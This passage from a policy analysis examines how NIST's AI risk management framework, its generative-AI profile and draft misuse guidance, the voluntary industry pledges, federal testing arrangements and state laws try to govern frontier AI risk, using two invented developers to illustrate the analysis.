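Alder would still be better off with the profile than without it. It would have a test plan before training began, a threat model, contact with national security officials, regular attempts to break its safeguards and protection for whistleblowers. The framework alone led it to few of these. But Alder and Birch could both do all 31 things and keep their different tolerances, 50 expected deaths a year for Alder and 1 for Birch.

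The omission of thresholds follows from NIST's definition of a profile as an application of the framework based on the user's own requirements, resources and risk tolerance. A profile with a fixed tolerance would have been a different kind of document. There was also reason for caution because NIST described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and a pass mark on a poor test can do harm by giving false assurance. Even so, NIST could have included an optional worked example of a threshold for biology, as it did for many less dangerous subjects in its other guidance.

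### NIST's guidance on misuse

On the day it published the profile, NIST also released a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal AI testing centre that the Commerce Department had set up within NIST, wrote the draft. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) gave September 9, 2024 as the deadline for comments. This guidance was much closer to what a frontier developer needed, since it was mainly for the companies that first build large models and covered only the deliberate use of those models to cause harm.

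The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025. It has seven objectives: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, respond to misuse, and disclose what the company does. Each objective has practices, recommendations and examples of records a company could keep.

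Before training, Alder would look at models similar to the one it plans to build and forecast what its own will be able to do. It would then write threat profiles, each describing a possible attacker, the chain of tasks between the attacker and the harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. For a pathogen, the chain might run from choosing an agent through acquiring materials and growing it to releasing it. Alder would then estimate the likelihood and impact for each profile. Estimating risk this way is better than following the framework's general request to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, because biologists can argue about each link in a chain separately.

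Testing would take place during and after training. A developer can start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It should also try to get the best possible performance out of the model, since an attacker will. When a red team works on a substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, so that if skilled testers fail at it, attackers will probably fail at the real one.

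The institute's appendix on chemical and biological weapons pointed out a difficulty with this approach. The best models often already matched human experts on tasks simpler than real misuse, so tests of those tasks had limited use. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes might still not be dangerous. As models improve and more of them pass, developers have to turn to "uplift studies", which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. The most reliable of these studies take place in a real laboratory and are slow and expensive.

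The appendix also offers a method that takes fewer resources, in which a developer compares its model with an older one whose risks it understands better. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives meaningful help with making a virus, and a developer finds that model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory work. The developer "might conclude" that B's risk is manageable. Companies should treat this method with care, because a model that scores below a dangerous one can still be dangerous. The conclusion would be much stronger if the studies had found that A gave little help and B did worse still.

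Much of AI 800-1 rests on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in the second draft. The idea is sensible, and Alder's estimate of 20 added deaths used it. But the institute counted existing AI models among the tools already available to attackers, so a model can be judged to add less risk if a similar one was released first.

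Birch held back its identical model because of the 20 added deaths. Once Alder has released its own, the expected toll is 30 deaths a year whatever Birch does. Birch's model now adds roughly no deaths, so Birch can release it and stay within its tolerance of 1. Birch is right that holding back would save nobody, but the company with the highest tolerance ends up setting the level of risk for everyone, and each later model is measured against a baseline that earlier models have already raised.

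The institute did not set a tolerance either. Under Practice 2.1, a developer considers risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect its legal obligations. It may also revise its plans when something affects that tolerance, such as an increase in expected benefits. The closest thing to a stop rule applies to models that are safe only as long as they stay secret. A company should develop such a model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. The company again decides what counts as sufficient.

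More than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the second draft and proposed five changes, the first of which was to add risk thresholds. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, approved of the institute's openness about the second draft's narrow scope, and noted that the draft does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

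The institute excluded accidental harms to public safety, and NIST had excluded speculative risks from the profile, so neither covers a model that escapes human control without anyone intending it. Of the three dangers in the order's definition, NIST therefore wrote detailed guidance on weapons and cyberattacks but very little on loss of human control.

### The Berkeley profile

The University of California, Berkeley researchers who had pressed NIST on catastrophic risk in 2022 wrote their own profile for general-purpose AI. They published version 1.0 in November 2023, eight months before NIST published the official profile. Both profiles follow the framework's subcategories, but the Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models.

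The Berkeley team gave priority to some subcategories that NIST would later leave empty. Under Map 1.5, it advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under Manage 1.1, it asks them to check identified risks whenever they decide whether to begin a major new stage of development or deployment. Under Map 5.1, it asks whether a model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm. This makes assessing catastrophic risk part of the ordinary sequence of work, which the framework does not do.

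The team also tested a draft of the guidance on four large models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. It compared the guidance with what each developer appeared to have done. This helped check whether someone could apply the guidance to a real model, which NIST had not shown for its framework.

The trial is weak evidence that the guidance makes models safer. The developers had already released all four models, so the profile could not have changed any decision about them. Outsiders can also see only what a company publishes, so a developer with good private records may look worse than one with a long public report. The people who wrote the guidance also judged it. A stronger trial would have given the profile to a developer before training and recorded what the developer did differently.

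### Models released during the 400 days

While NIST and its volunteers worked on the profile, developers released several generations of models:

- July 11, 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2, two days after the working group's sign-up deadline
- July 18, 2023: Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download
- November 6, 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo
- December 6, 2023: Google's Gemini 1.0
- March 4, 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3
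- April 18, 2024: Meta's Llama 3
- May 13, 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o
- June 20, 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- July 23, 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, three days before the profile

Thirteen months is quick for a public process with thousands of members and a comment period, and NIST had taken about 18 months to produce the framework. Much of the profile also stays useful as models change, since a company needs a test plan and an incident procedure whichever model it is building. The delay matters more for statements about what models can do. NIST's finding that models offered minimal help with biological attacks came from studies of models that were already old when the profile appeared. Less than two months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

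A threshold written in 2023 could have gone out of date in the same way if it had named a particular test, but one that named an outcome would have lasted longer. For example, NIST might have advised against releasing a model that lets novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure much more often than they could without it. Developers would have had to keep inventing new tests, but the limit would not have changed with each generation of models.

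### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 was released. This ended the order's instructions to NIST but did not withdraw what NIST had already published. The profile had always been voluntary, so developers' duties did not change. NIST also kept its authority under the 2020 Act, which the AI Safety Institute had cited in AI 800-1 alongside the order.

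The profile has survived best. NIST's catalogue still lists it, under Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), with a last update on April 8, 2026. NIST's 2023 announcement of the working group has the same update date, so the update was probably a change to the website, and the profile's text is still that of July 2024. Texas has cited the profile in a statute.

The profile's content may change. In its July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction concerned the framework, but the profile has entries on harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts. The weapons entry is at less political risk, though it probably needs new evidence more than any other.

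AI 800-1 has remained a draft. Comments closed on March 15, 2025, and NIST's page on the document shows no final version. Developers can still follow it, and its appendices on biology and cyberattacks are among the most practical guidance NIST has issued for frontier models. But a draft is harder for a law or contract to rely on, because NIST can abandon it without explanation.

The Berkeley profile did not depend on the order. Version 1.1 came out in January 2025, the month the order was revoked. A university team can update its advice whenever it likes, but it lacks NIST's standing with legislators and its backing from Congress.

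## Attaching the framework to government purchasing and company pledges

Like the framework they build on, NIST's profile and guidelines are voluntary. In 2023 there were two ways to press companies to use the framework without passing a law on AI developers. The federal government could refuse to buy AI from suppliers that did not use it, or companies could publicly promise to use it. Microsoft proposed the purchasing requirement in May 2023 and made a public promise in July.

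### Microsoft's plan for federal purchasing

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on May 25, makes five points, the first of which is to build on the framework, then four months old. Microsoft promised the White House that it would implement the framework over the summer. The company also wanted President Biden to sign an executive order requiring suppliers of "critical AI systems" to the government to declare that they were implementing it too. Such an order needs no vote in Congress, because a president can tell federal agencies what purchasing terms to set.

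The plan had five parts:

1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, would tell agencies to buy AI for certain uses only from suppliers that had attested to meeting a minimum bar for implementing the framework.
2. A new programme office at NIST would set the bar, give continuing guidance and promote the framework across agencies.
3. The OMB and the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, would write standard contract terms obliging suppliers to take a baseline set of actions. Agencies could choose whether to use them.
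4. The programme office would help to train purchasing officials, who would learn to judge whether a product met the standards.
5. Agencies might have to follow the framework in the AI they build themselves.

Microsoft left the programme office to decide what the minimum bar would require, and that decision would have determined how much assurance a supplier's signature gave. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the invented firms with the same model and very different risk tolerances, both wanted to sell to the government. If the bar required only a written tolerance and a safety report, both could sign honestly. If it capped the tolerance, Birch could sign and Alder could not. NIST had declined to set a tolerance in the framework, so its programme office would have had to make a choice the agency had so far avoided.

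Microsoft also suggested limiting the requirement at first to "critical decision systems", meaning AI that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Software that ranks applicants for housing aid would qualify. This limit matched the approach of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in 2022.

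A frontier model could therefore reach the public without any attestation. Alder could launch its model as a chatbot without ever dealing with a federal agency. If the Social Security Administration later bought a version to sort disability claims, Alder would attest for that sale, and officials would mainly want to know whether the system treated claimants accurately and fairly. Someone trying to make a pathogen would be using the public chatbot, which that attestation would not cover. Microsoft proposed a separate system of licences for the most capable models.

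The purchasing plan also suited Microsoft commercially. The company had helped develop the framework and described its internal rules as closely aligned with it, so meeting the requirement would probably have cost Microsoft less than it would have cost a smaller supplier starting from nothing. Microsoft did suggest that the programme office write guidance to help small and medium-sized organisations.

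### The precedent in secure software

Microsoft pointed out that the government already used self-attestation, a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a standard, to improve the cybersecurity of what it buys. The scheme grew out of a Russian spying operation discovered in late 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many federal agencies used. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told NIST to identify good practices for building software securely. NIST published them in February 2022 as the Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218).

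That September, the OMB told agencies to use software only from producers that attested to following NIST's practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a common attestation form, which a company's chief executive or an authorised deputy has to sign. A producer that could not attest to a practice could explain what it did instead and give a plan for adopting it.

The signature matters because of the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Prosecutors have used the law on cybersecurity promises. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts. A supplier would have faced the same liability for knowingly making a false attestation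 to the framework, which is an advantage over a promise in a press release.

The comparison is weaker on content. CISA's form covers, for example, whether a company protects the environment in which it builds software and whether it uses automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. An outsider with access could check either in an afternoon. Microsoft (2023) reported in a list of commitments dated July 19, 2023, that it had already mapped its secure-development process to SP 800-218, which is possible because the practices are fairly specific. Under the AI framework, a supplier chooses its own metrics, thresholds and risk tolerance, so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a company had lied about meeting outcomes it was free to define.

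The software scheme also had almost no record when Microsoft recommended copying it. CISA did not publish the final form until March 2024, more than nine months after Microsoft's plan. Less than two years later, in January 2026, the OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement, saying it had put compliance ahead of real security, and left agencies to decide how to check their suppliers. The withdrawal shows how easily one administration can undo a purchasing rule that another made by executive action, though it is little evidence of whether attestation made software safer.

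### The Federal AI Risk Management Act

President Biden did not adopt Microsoft's proposal. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in November 2023 that his Executive Order 14110, issued the month before, referred to the framework several times but did not require all federal agencies to adopt it. Three days after he signed the order, Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require this. They hoped to apply to government what they saw as sensible guidelines that private companies already used, according to the Office of Senator Jerry Moran's *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023).

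The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have bound executive departments and agencies. NIST would have written guidelines on using the framework, the OMB would have required agencies to follow them, and each agency would have brought its own AI policies into line. A company that sold nothing to the government would have had no new duties.

Companies that did sell to the government would have had to attest to meeting standards consistent with the framework before an agency could buy from them. Their contracts would have required them to take certain actions in line with the framework. They would also have had to provide "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" so that the government could test what it was buying. This last condition went well beyond Microsoft's plan, because an agency with that access could check a system itself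 instead of relying on the company's attestation. NIST's director would have defined appropriate access, so the strength of the condition depended on a decision that had not yet been made.

The bill was also wider than Microsoft's plan because it covered AI purchases in general. If an agency bought a general-purpose chatbot for its office staff, the developer would have had to attest, even if staff used it to draft memos rather than to decide who gets benefits. The standards had to be "tailored to risks that could endanger people and the planet", which could include catastrophic risks. But the bill kept NIST's definition of a profile, which leaves risk tolerance to the user, and it set no risk tolerance for suppliers.

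The bill exempted national security systems, which under federal law include systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exemption therefore excluded some of the uses in which a failure could do the most damage. A developer could have sold a model to an intelligence agency without attesting to anything under the bill.

The bill would also have taken a long time to work. It gave NIST a year from enactment to write its guidelines, the OMB 180 days after that, and the officials who write federal purchasing regulations another year. Even if it had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the regulations might not have arrived until May 2026, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

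The bill's supporters included Microsoft, Workday (a business-software company), IEEE-USA (which represents American engineers), and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, supported it because he thought it would help supply people who can evaluate AI, a complex task for which the government often lacks staff. The bill would have set up an initiative to recruit experts and lend them to agencies. Without them, an agency might receive a supplier's model and parameters and have nobody able to test them.

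In January 2024 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a companion bill in the House, as the Augusta Free Press reported. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the Senate bill as defunct in its entry *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*.

Government purchasing can also push a developer to weaken its safeguards. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. The government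 was using its position as a customer against limits that a developer had set for itself, so those who want purchasing rules to make AI safer are relying on the government to want that too.

### The White House pledges of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments and mentions the framework once, in the second. In that commitment, the companies agree to set up or join a forum where they can develop and adopt common standards for keeping frontier models safe, "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or future standards" on red-teaming and similar subjects.

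The companies promised to join a forum, and the framework is an example of what its members might adopt. A company therefore kept its promise by joining, even if the forum chose something else or the company made little use of the framework after the forum adopted it.

The pledges were more specific than the framework about dangerous capabilities. In the first commitment, the companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming that would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and the ability of models to copy themselves. NIST's framework, released six months earlier, had not listed any of these as subjects for testing. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them. But neither the framework nor any of the eight commitments sets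 a test result that would stop a release.

The pledges also covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, and the White House listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore didn't cover the models people were using in July 2023. They also wouldn't apply if a company well behind the leaders built and released a much stronger model than its last one, as long as that model didn't surpass the frontier.

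The White House changed the threshold for covered models in September 2023, when eight more companies signed its voluntary commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For these signatories, the threshold was the company's own most advanced model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". Signatories intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Apple signed in July 2024.

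Microsoft promised more than the group did. In its list of July 19, it committed to implementing the framework across the company and attesting in customer contracts that it is aligned with the framework. A bank that buys an AI service from Microsoft could therefore sue if the attestation turned out to be false, whereas it could do very little about a broken promise to the White House.

Microsoft's promise about the framework was the firmest that any company made in the 2023 pledges, but it has limits. "Alignment" has no agreed test, and a customer such as a bank would have to show that a false claim of alignment had caused it a loss. The people at risk from a misused model are mostly not Microsoft's customers, so they would have no contract to enforce.

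The promise also applied more to the seller of a model than to its developer. The frontier models that Microsoft sold in 2023 came mainly from OpenAI, and for those it promised to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available. For highly capable models of its own, it promised a safety plan before training and testing by outside experts before release. A customer who read that Microsoft was aligned with the framework therefore learned little about how OpenAI had made its decisions on GPT-4.

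### How well the companies kept their word

The White House did not set up any way to check whether companies kept the pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words, and scored all 16 signatories on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

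The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on capabilities and limits | 7 | 64% |
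| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most companies scored zero on protecting them. Wang and colleagues report the average score for this as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the lower figure and full marks in the higher one. This discrepancy has little effect on the overall average.

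The red-teaming score matters most for catastrophic risk. Seven companies had published evidence of internal testing and eight had published evidence of external testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered all the risk areas in the pledge. Amazon, for example, described repeated rounds of red-teaming on security, privacy and fairness, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves.

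All 16 companies passed the indicator that mentions the framework because they belonged to a consortium that the federal AI testing centre had set up at NIST, which counts as joining a forum. Passing does not show that any of them used the framework. The researchers found evidence that only seven companies belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government.

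Some of the high scores are also generous. A company that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling their output, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points. Companies also received credit for a good step even when something else they did worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

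Other scores are probably too low. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, yet a company with excellent security scored zero if it published nothing about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, but some signatories may have had few duties under the pledges because they had not built a model above the threshold. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than it seems.

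It is even harder to say whether the pledges changed anything. The companies that signed first scored higher, but they may have been doing most of these things already, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing, so a fair test isn't possible. The study does show that, 17 months after the first pledges, the public could confirm only about half of what companies had promised. The researchers recommended that future commitments be more precise, suit each company's role, and include a report on what each company has done.

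### When a broken pledge is deception

A pledge is not a law, but a company that says false things about its products can break one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement of 1983, it set out what counts as deception:

- The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
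- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. It presumes that an express claim about a product is material. Suppose Alder's website says that outside biologists test every major model before release, and Alder then releases one that no biologist has tested. The website's claim is a false statement of fact about the product, and hospitals and schools may well have chosen Alder because of it. The FTC would have a reasonably strong case.

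Most of the 2023 wording is much harder to enforce. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and to "invest in" security for model weights. A company that held one meeting and hired one engineer could argue that it had done both. Claims to follow the NIST framework have the same problem. A company that adopts the framework chooses which parts to use, so its claim may be nearly impossible to disprove unless it has done nothing at all.

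A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. A company that made the promise sincerely, later changed its mind and said so openly has probably not deceived anyone. Signatories could withdraw from the 2023 pledges at any time without advance notice. The pledges were also made to the White House, so the FTC would do better to rely on what a company told its customers.

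For a first offence, the FTC typically obtains an order forbidding the company from repeating it, and large fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Both act after the false statement, and possibly after the harm. Deception law protects people's ability to trust what a seller tells them, so it doesn't penalize a developer for honestly publishing a very high risk tolerance.

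The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sound legal advice, but it works against what Wang and colleagues recommended. A more precise pledge is easier to check and enforce, which gives a careful lawyer more reason to advise against it.

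### Federal testing in 2026

By 2026 the main pledge the government wanted from frontier developers was to give it access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the federal AI testing centre evaluate their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, when the centre reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware noted that the centre still had no permanent legal standing.

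On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up voluntary testing of the most capable models. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer that refuses to take part can still release its model.

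Press accounts differ on when the 30 days fall. CBS News reported that they come before a model's release, while MeriTalk reported that they come before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". The second version would bring the government in earlier, since developers often give selected companies a model before the public gets it. Testers would then be more likely to find problems while they are still easy to fix.

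By the beginning of August, the White House had finalised an arrangement for voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported it in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The testing centre also evaluates models for biological and chemical risks. In May it was unclear how the companies' existing agreements would fit with a new review process.

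The government had not published the arrangement's text when CBS News reported on it in September 2026. Outsiders could not tell what standards companies had to meet, and neither the government nor the developers had to release results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the White House in a letter to publish the text.

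There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed list of what a model can do to a computer network would help attackers. But the government could publish the criteria and the names of participants without publishing the results. The 2023 pledges had a public text but no official checks. The 2026 arrangement improves on them by adding official tests, but it has no published promises, so Wang and colleagues could not repeat their scoring exercise on it.

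Secrecy also makes the testers' independence more important, since nobody outside can check their conclusions. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre. A House bill of November 10 would go further and make pre-release reviews mandatory.

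### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though the signatories' controls were described at the time as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

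Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers:

- Technical controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team: its members check that the controls work and see that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: it assesses the same controls independently.
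- An independent committee of the board: it receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

Like the framework, the accord includes executive responsibility and regular assessments. It is stricter about who does the assessing. NIST let a company choose between its own staff and outsiders, while the signatories have agreed to use both. The accord also covers models in training and names the danger of a model hacking into systems on its own, which NIST had largely left out of its guidance.

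NIST's role in the arrangement is much less clear than it was in 2023. The earlier pledge cited NIST's framework as its example of a shared standard, while under the accord the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves. The government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a testing method, so two companies could pass audits based on quite different tests. The four layers also don't include a common level of risk at which a company has to stop.

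The accord's promises are at least easier to check than those of 2023, because whether a company has an independent board committee or has hired an outside evaluator is a matter of fact. If a signatory told its customers that it had done both when it had done neither, the FTC would have a much simpler case than it would over a promise to "work toward" something. Judging the quality of the evaluator's work would be harder, and a company could meet the accord's terms with a weak evaluator.

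## Writing the framework into statute

A statute can bind every developer that does business in a state or country, whereas a company can avoid a purchasing rule by not selling to the government and a pledge by not signing it. Since 2023, legislators in Congress and several states have drafted laws that rely on NIST's work. The effect of each law depends heavily on the few words that connect it to NIST's document.

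### Five ways to cite a document

Suppose a state wants developers to show, before releasing a model, that its remaining risk is within the developer's risk tolerance. The framework already contains this outcome, under Measure 2.6. The legislature could make it law in five ways.

1. Fixed version. The law requires developers to meet Measure 2.6 of version 1.0, dated January 2023. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it has the same effect as copying the text into the law.
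2. Latest version. The law requires developers to meet Measure 2.6 in whatever version of the framework is current.
3. Safe harbour. The law imposes a general duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent mass harm, and protects a developer from liability if it can show that it met Measure 2.6.
4. Duty to consider. The law requires developers to consider Measure 2.6 before a release.
5. Agency rules. The law orders an agency to issue rules on how developers must show that a model is safe, with the framework as a starting point.

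NIST could then rewrite the framework without the comparison between remaining risk and tolerance, withdraw it, or publish nothing more while models become far more capable. For a developer like the invented firm Alder, the results would be as follows.

| Method | NIST rewrites the text | NIST withdraws the text | NIST publishes nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Duty unchanged | Duty unchanged, but Alder needs an archived copy | Duty unchanged and increasingly out of date |
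| Latest version | Alder no longer has to make the comparison | Unclear; a court might apply the last version or find no duty at all | Duty unchanged and increasingly out of date |
| Safe harbour | General duty unchanged, but the defence is easier to earn | General duty unchanged, but Alder may lose its defence | Old precautions still earn the defence |
| Duty to consider | Alder considers the new text | Alder has nothing to consider | Alder considers an old text |
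| Agency rules | Rules unchanged until the agency amends them | Rules unchanged until the agency amends them | The agency can go further by itself, unless the law makes it wait for NIST |

A revision can also add duties. If NIST added a laboratory study to Measure 2.6, a latest-version law would require Alder to run one from the day of publication, perhaps in the week it planned to release a model. Legislators can soften this with a grace period. A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches gives companies a defence if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, and allows them a year to meet any revised version.

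The duty to consider is the weakest of the five. Alder could meet it with a memo recording that its managers had read Measure 2.6 and decided not to follow it. A prosecutor or a victim's lawyer could still use the memo after an accident, so the duty has some effect on a careful company.

If the state rarely enforces its general duty, Alder has little reason to qualify for the safe harbour defence. If the state does enforce the duty, the defence can be a strong incentive, but it also protects companies whose precautions are weaker in practice than on paper.

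None of the first four methods supplies the risk tolerance that NIST left open. Under a fixed-version law, Alder would have a legal duty to keep its model within 50 expected deaths a year, and its rival Birch within 1, because those are the limits the companies chose. This would help, because Alder could no longer ignore its own policy when a release date was near, but it could raise its limit to 100 the following year. To prevent this, the legislature has to write a limit into the law or order an agency to choose one.

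Relying on agency rules is also risky because the agency may never write them. NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, has been a draft since July 2024. A law requiring developers to follow the final version would still have imposed no obligations on them in December 2026.

### The worry about text that can change

The latest-version method also raises a constitutional question. If the law binds people to whatever NIST publishes next, NIST's staff can change what is illegal without debate or a vote by elected legislators. The staff could probably also skip the usual process of proposed rules and public comments, since federal law exempts most guidance from it.

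American courts handle this problem under the non-delegation doctrine, which forbids a legislature to give away its lawmaking power. The federal courts apply it leniently. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate decisions to agencies as long as it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court rejected a challenge to the charges that subsidise telephone and internet service. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), it upheld a federal statute that applies a state's criminal law on federal land in that state, including crimes the state creates later. A federal law citing the latest version of the framework would therefore probably survive a non-delegation challenge.

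State laws are less predictable because each state has its own constitution. Some state courts have refused to let a legislature adopt future versions of a federal or private document. Others have upheld such laws by reading them as referring only to the version that existed when the legislature acted. The objection to adopting future versions is stronger when a private body writes the text. Colorado's 2024 law cites ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, alongside the framework. Companies must buy a copy to read it, and American voters have no control over the organisation that revises it.

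Federal agencies avoid the problem in their own rules. When an agency incorporates an outside document, it adopts only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and it must publish a new rule to adopt a later one. As a result, rules go out of date. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted many industry standards in 1971, and some stayed in its rules for decades after the industry had replaced them. A delay that long would make a rule on frontier models useless.

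This concern is a practical one because the White House gave an instruction in 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A state that cited the latest version in an anti-discrimination law would adopt that change even if all its legislators opposed it. A future president could order changes in the other direction, and a conservative state would then have the same complaint.

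One reasonable compromise is for the statute to name a fixed version of the framework and let a state official adopt later versions after public comment. The state then decides which changes bind its residents, and the law can still keep up with NIST's revisions. This approach needs an official with the time and expertise to read each revision.

### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the main attempt in Congress in 2023 to base a binding law for private companies on the framework. They introduced their bill with four colleagues on November 15, and Thune said it would set "common-sense safety and security guardrails for the highest-risk AI applications", as ExecutiveGov reported. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), combined several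 of the five methods.

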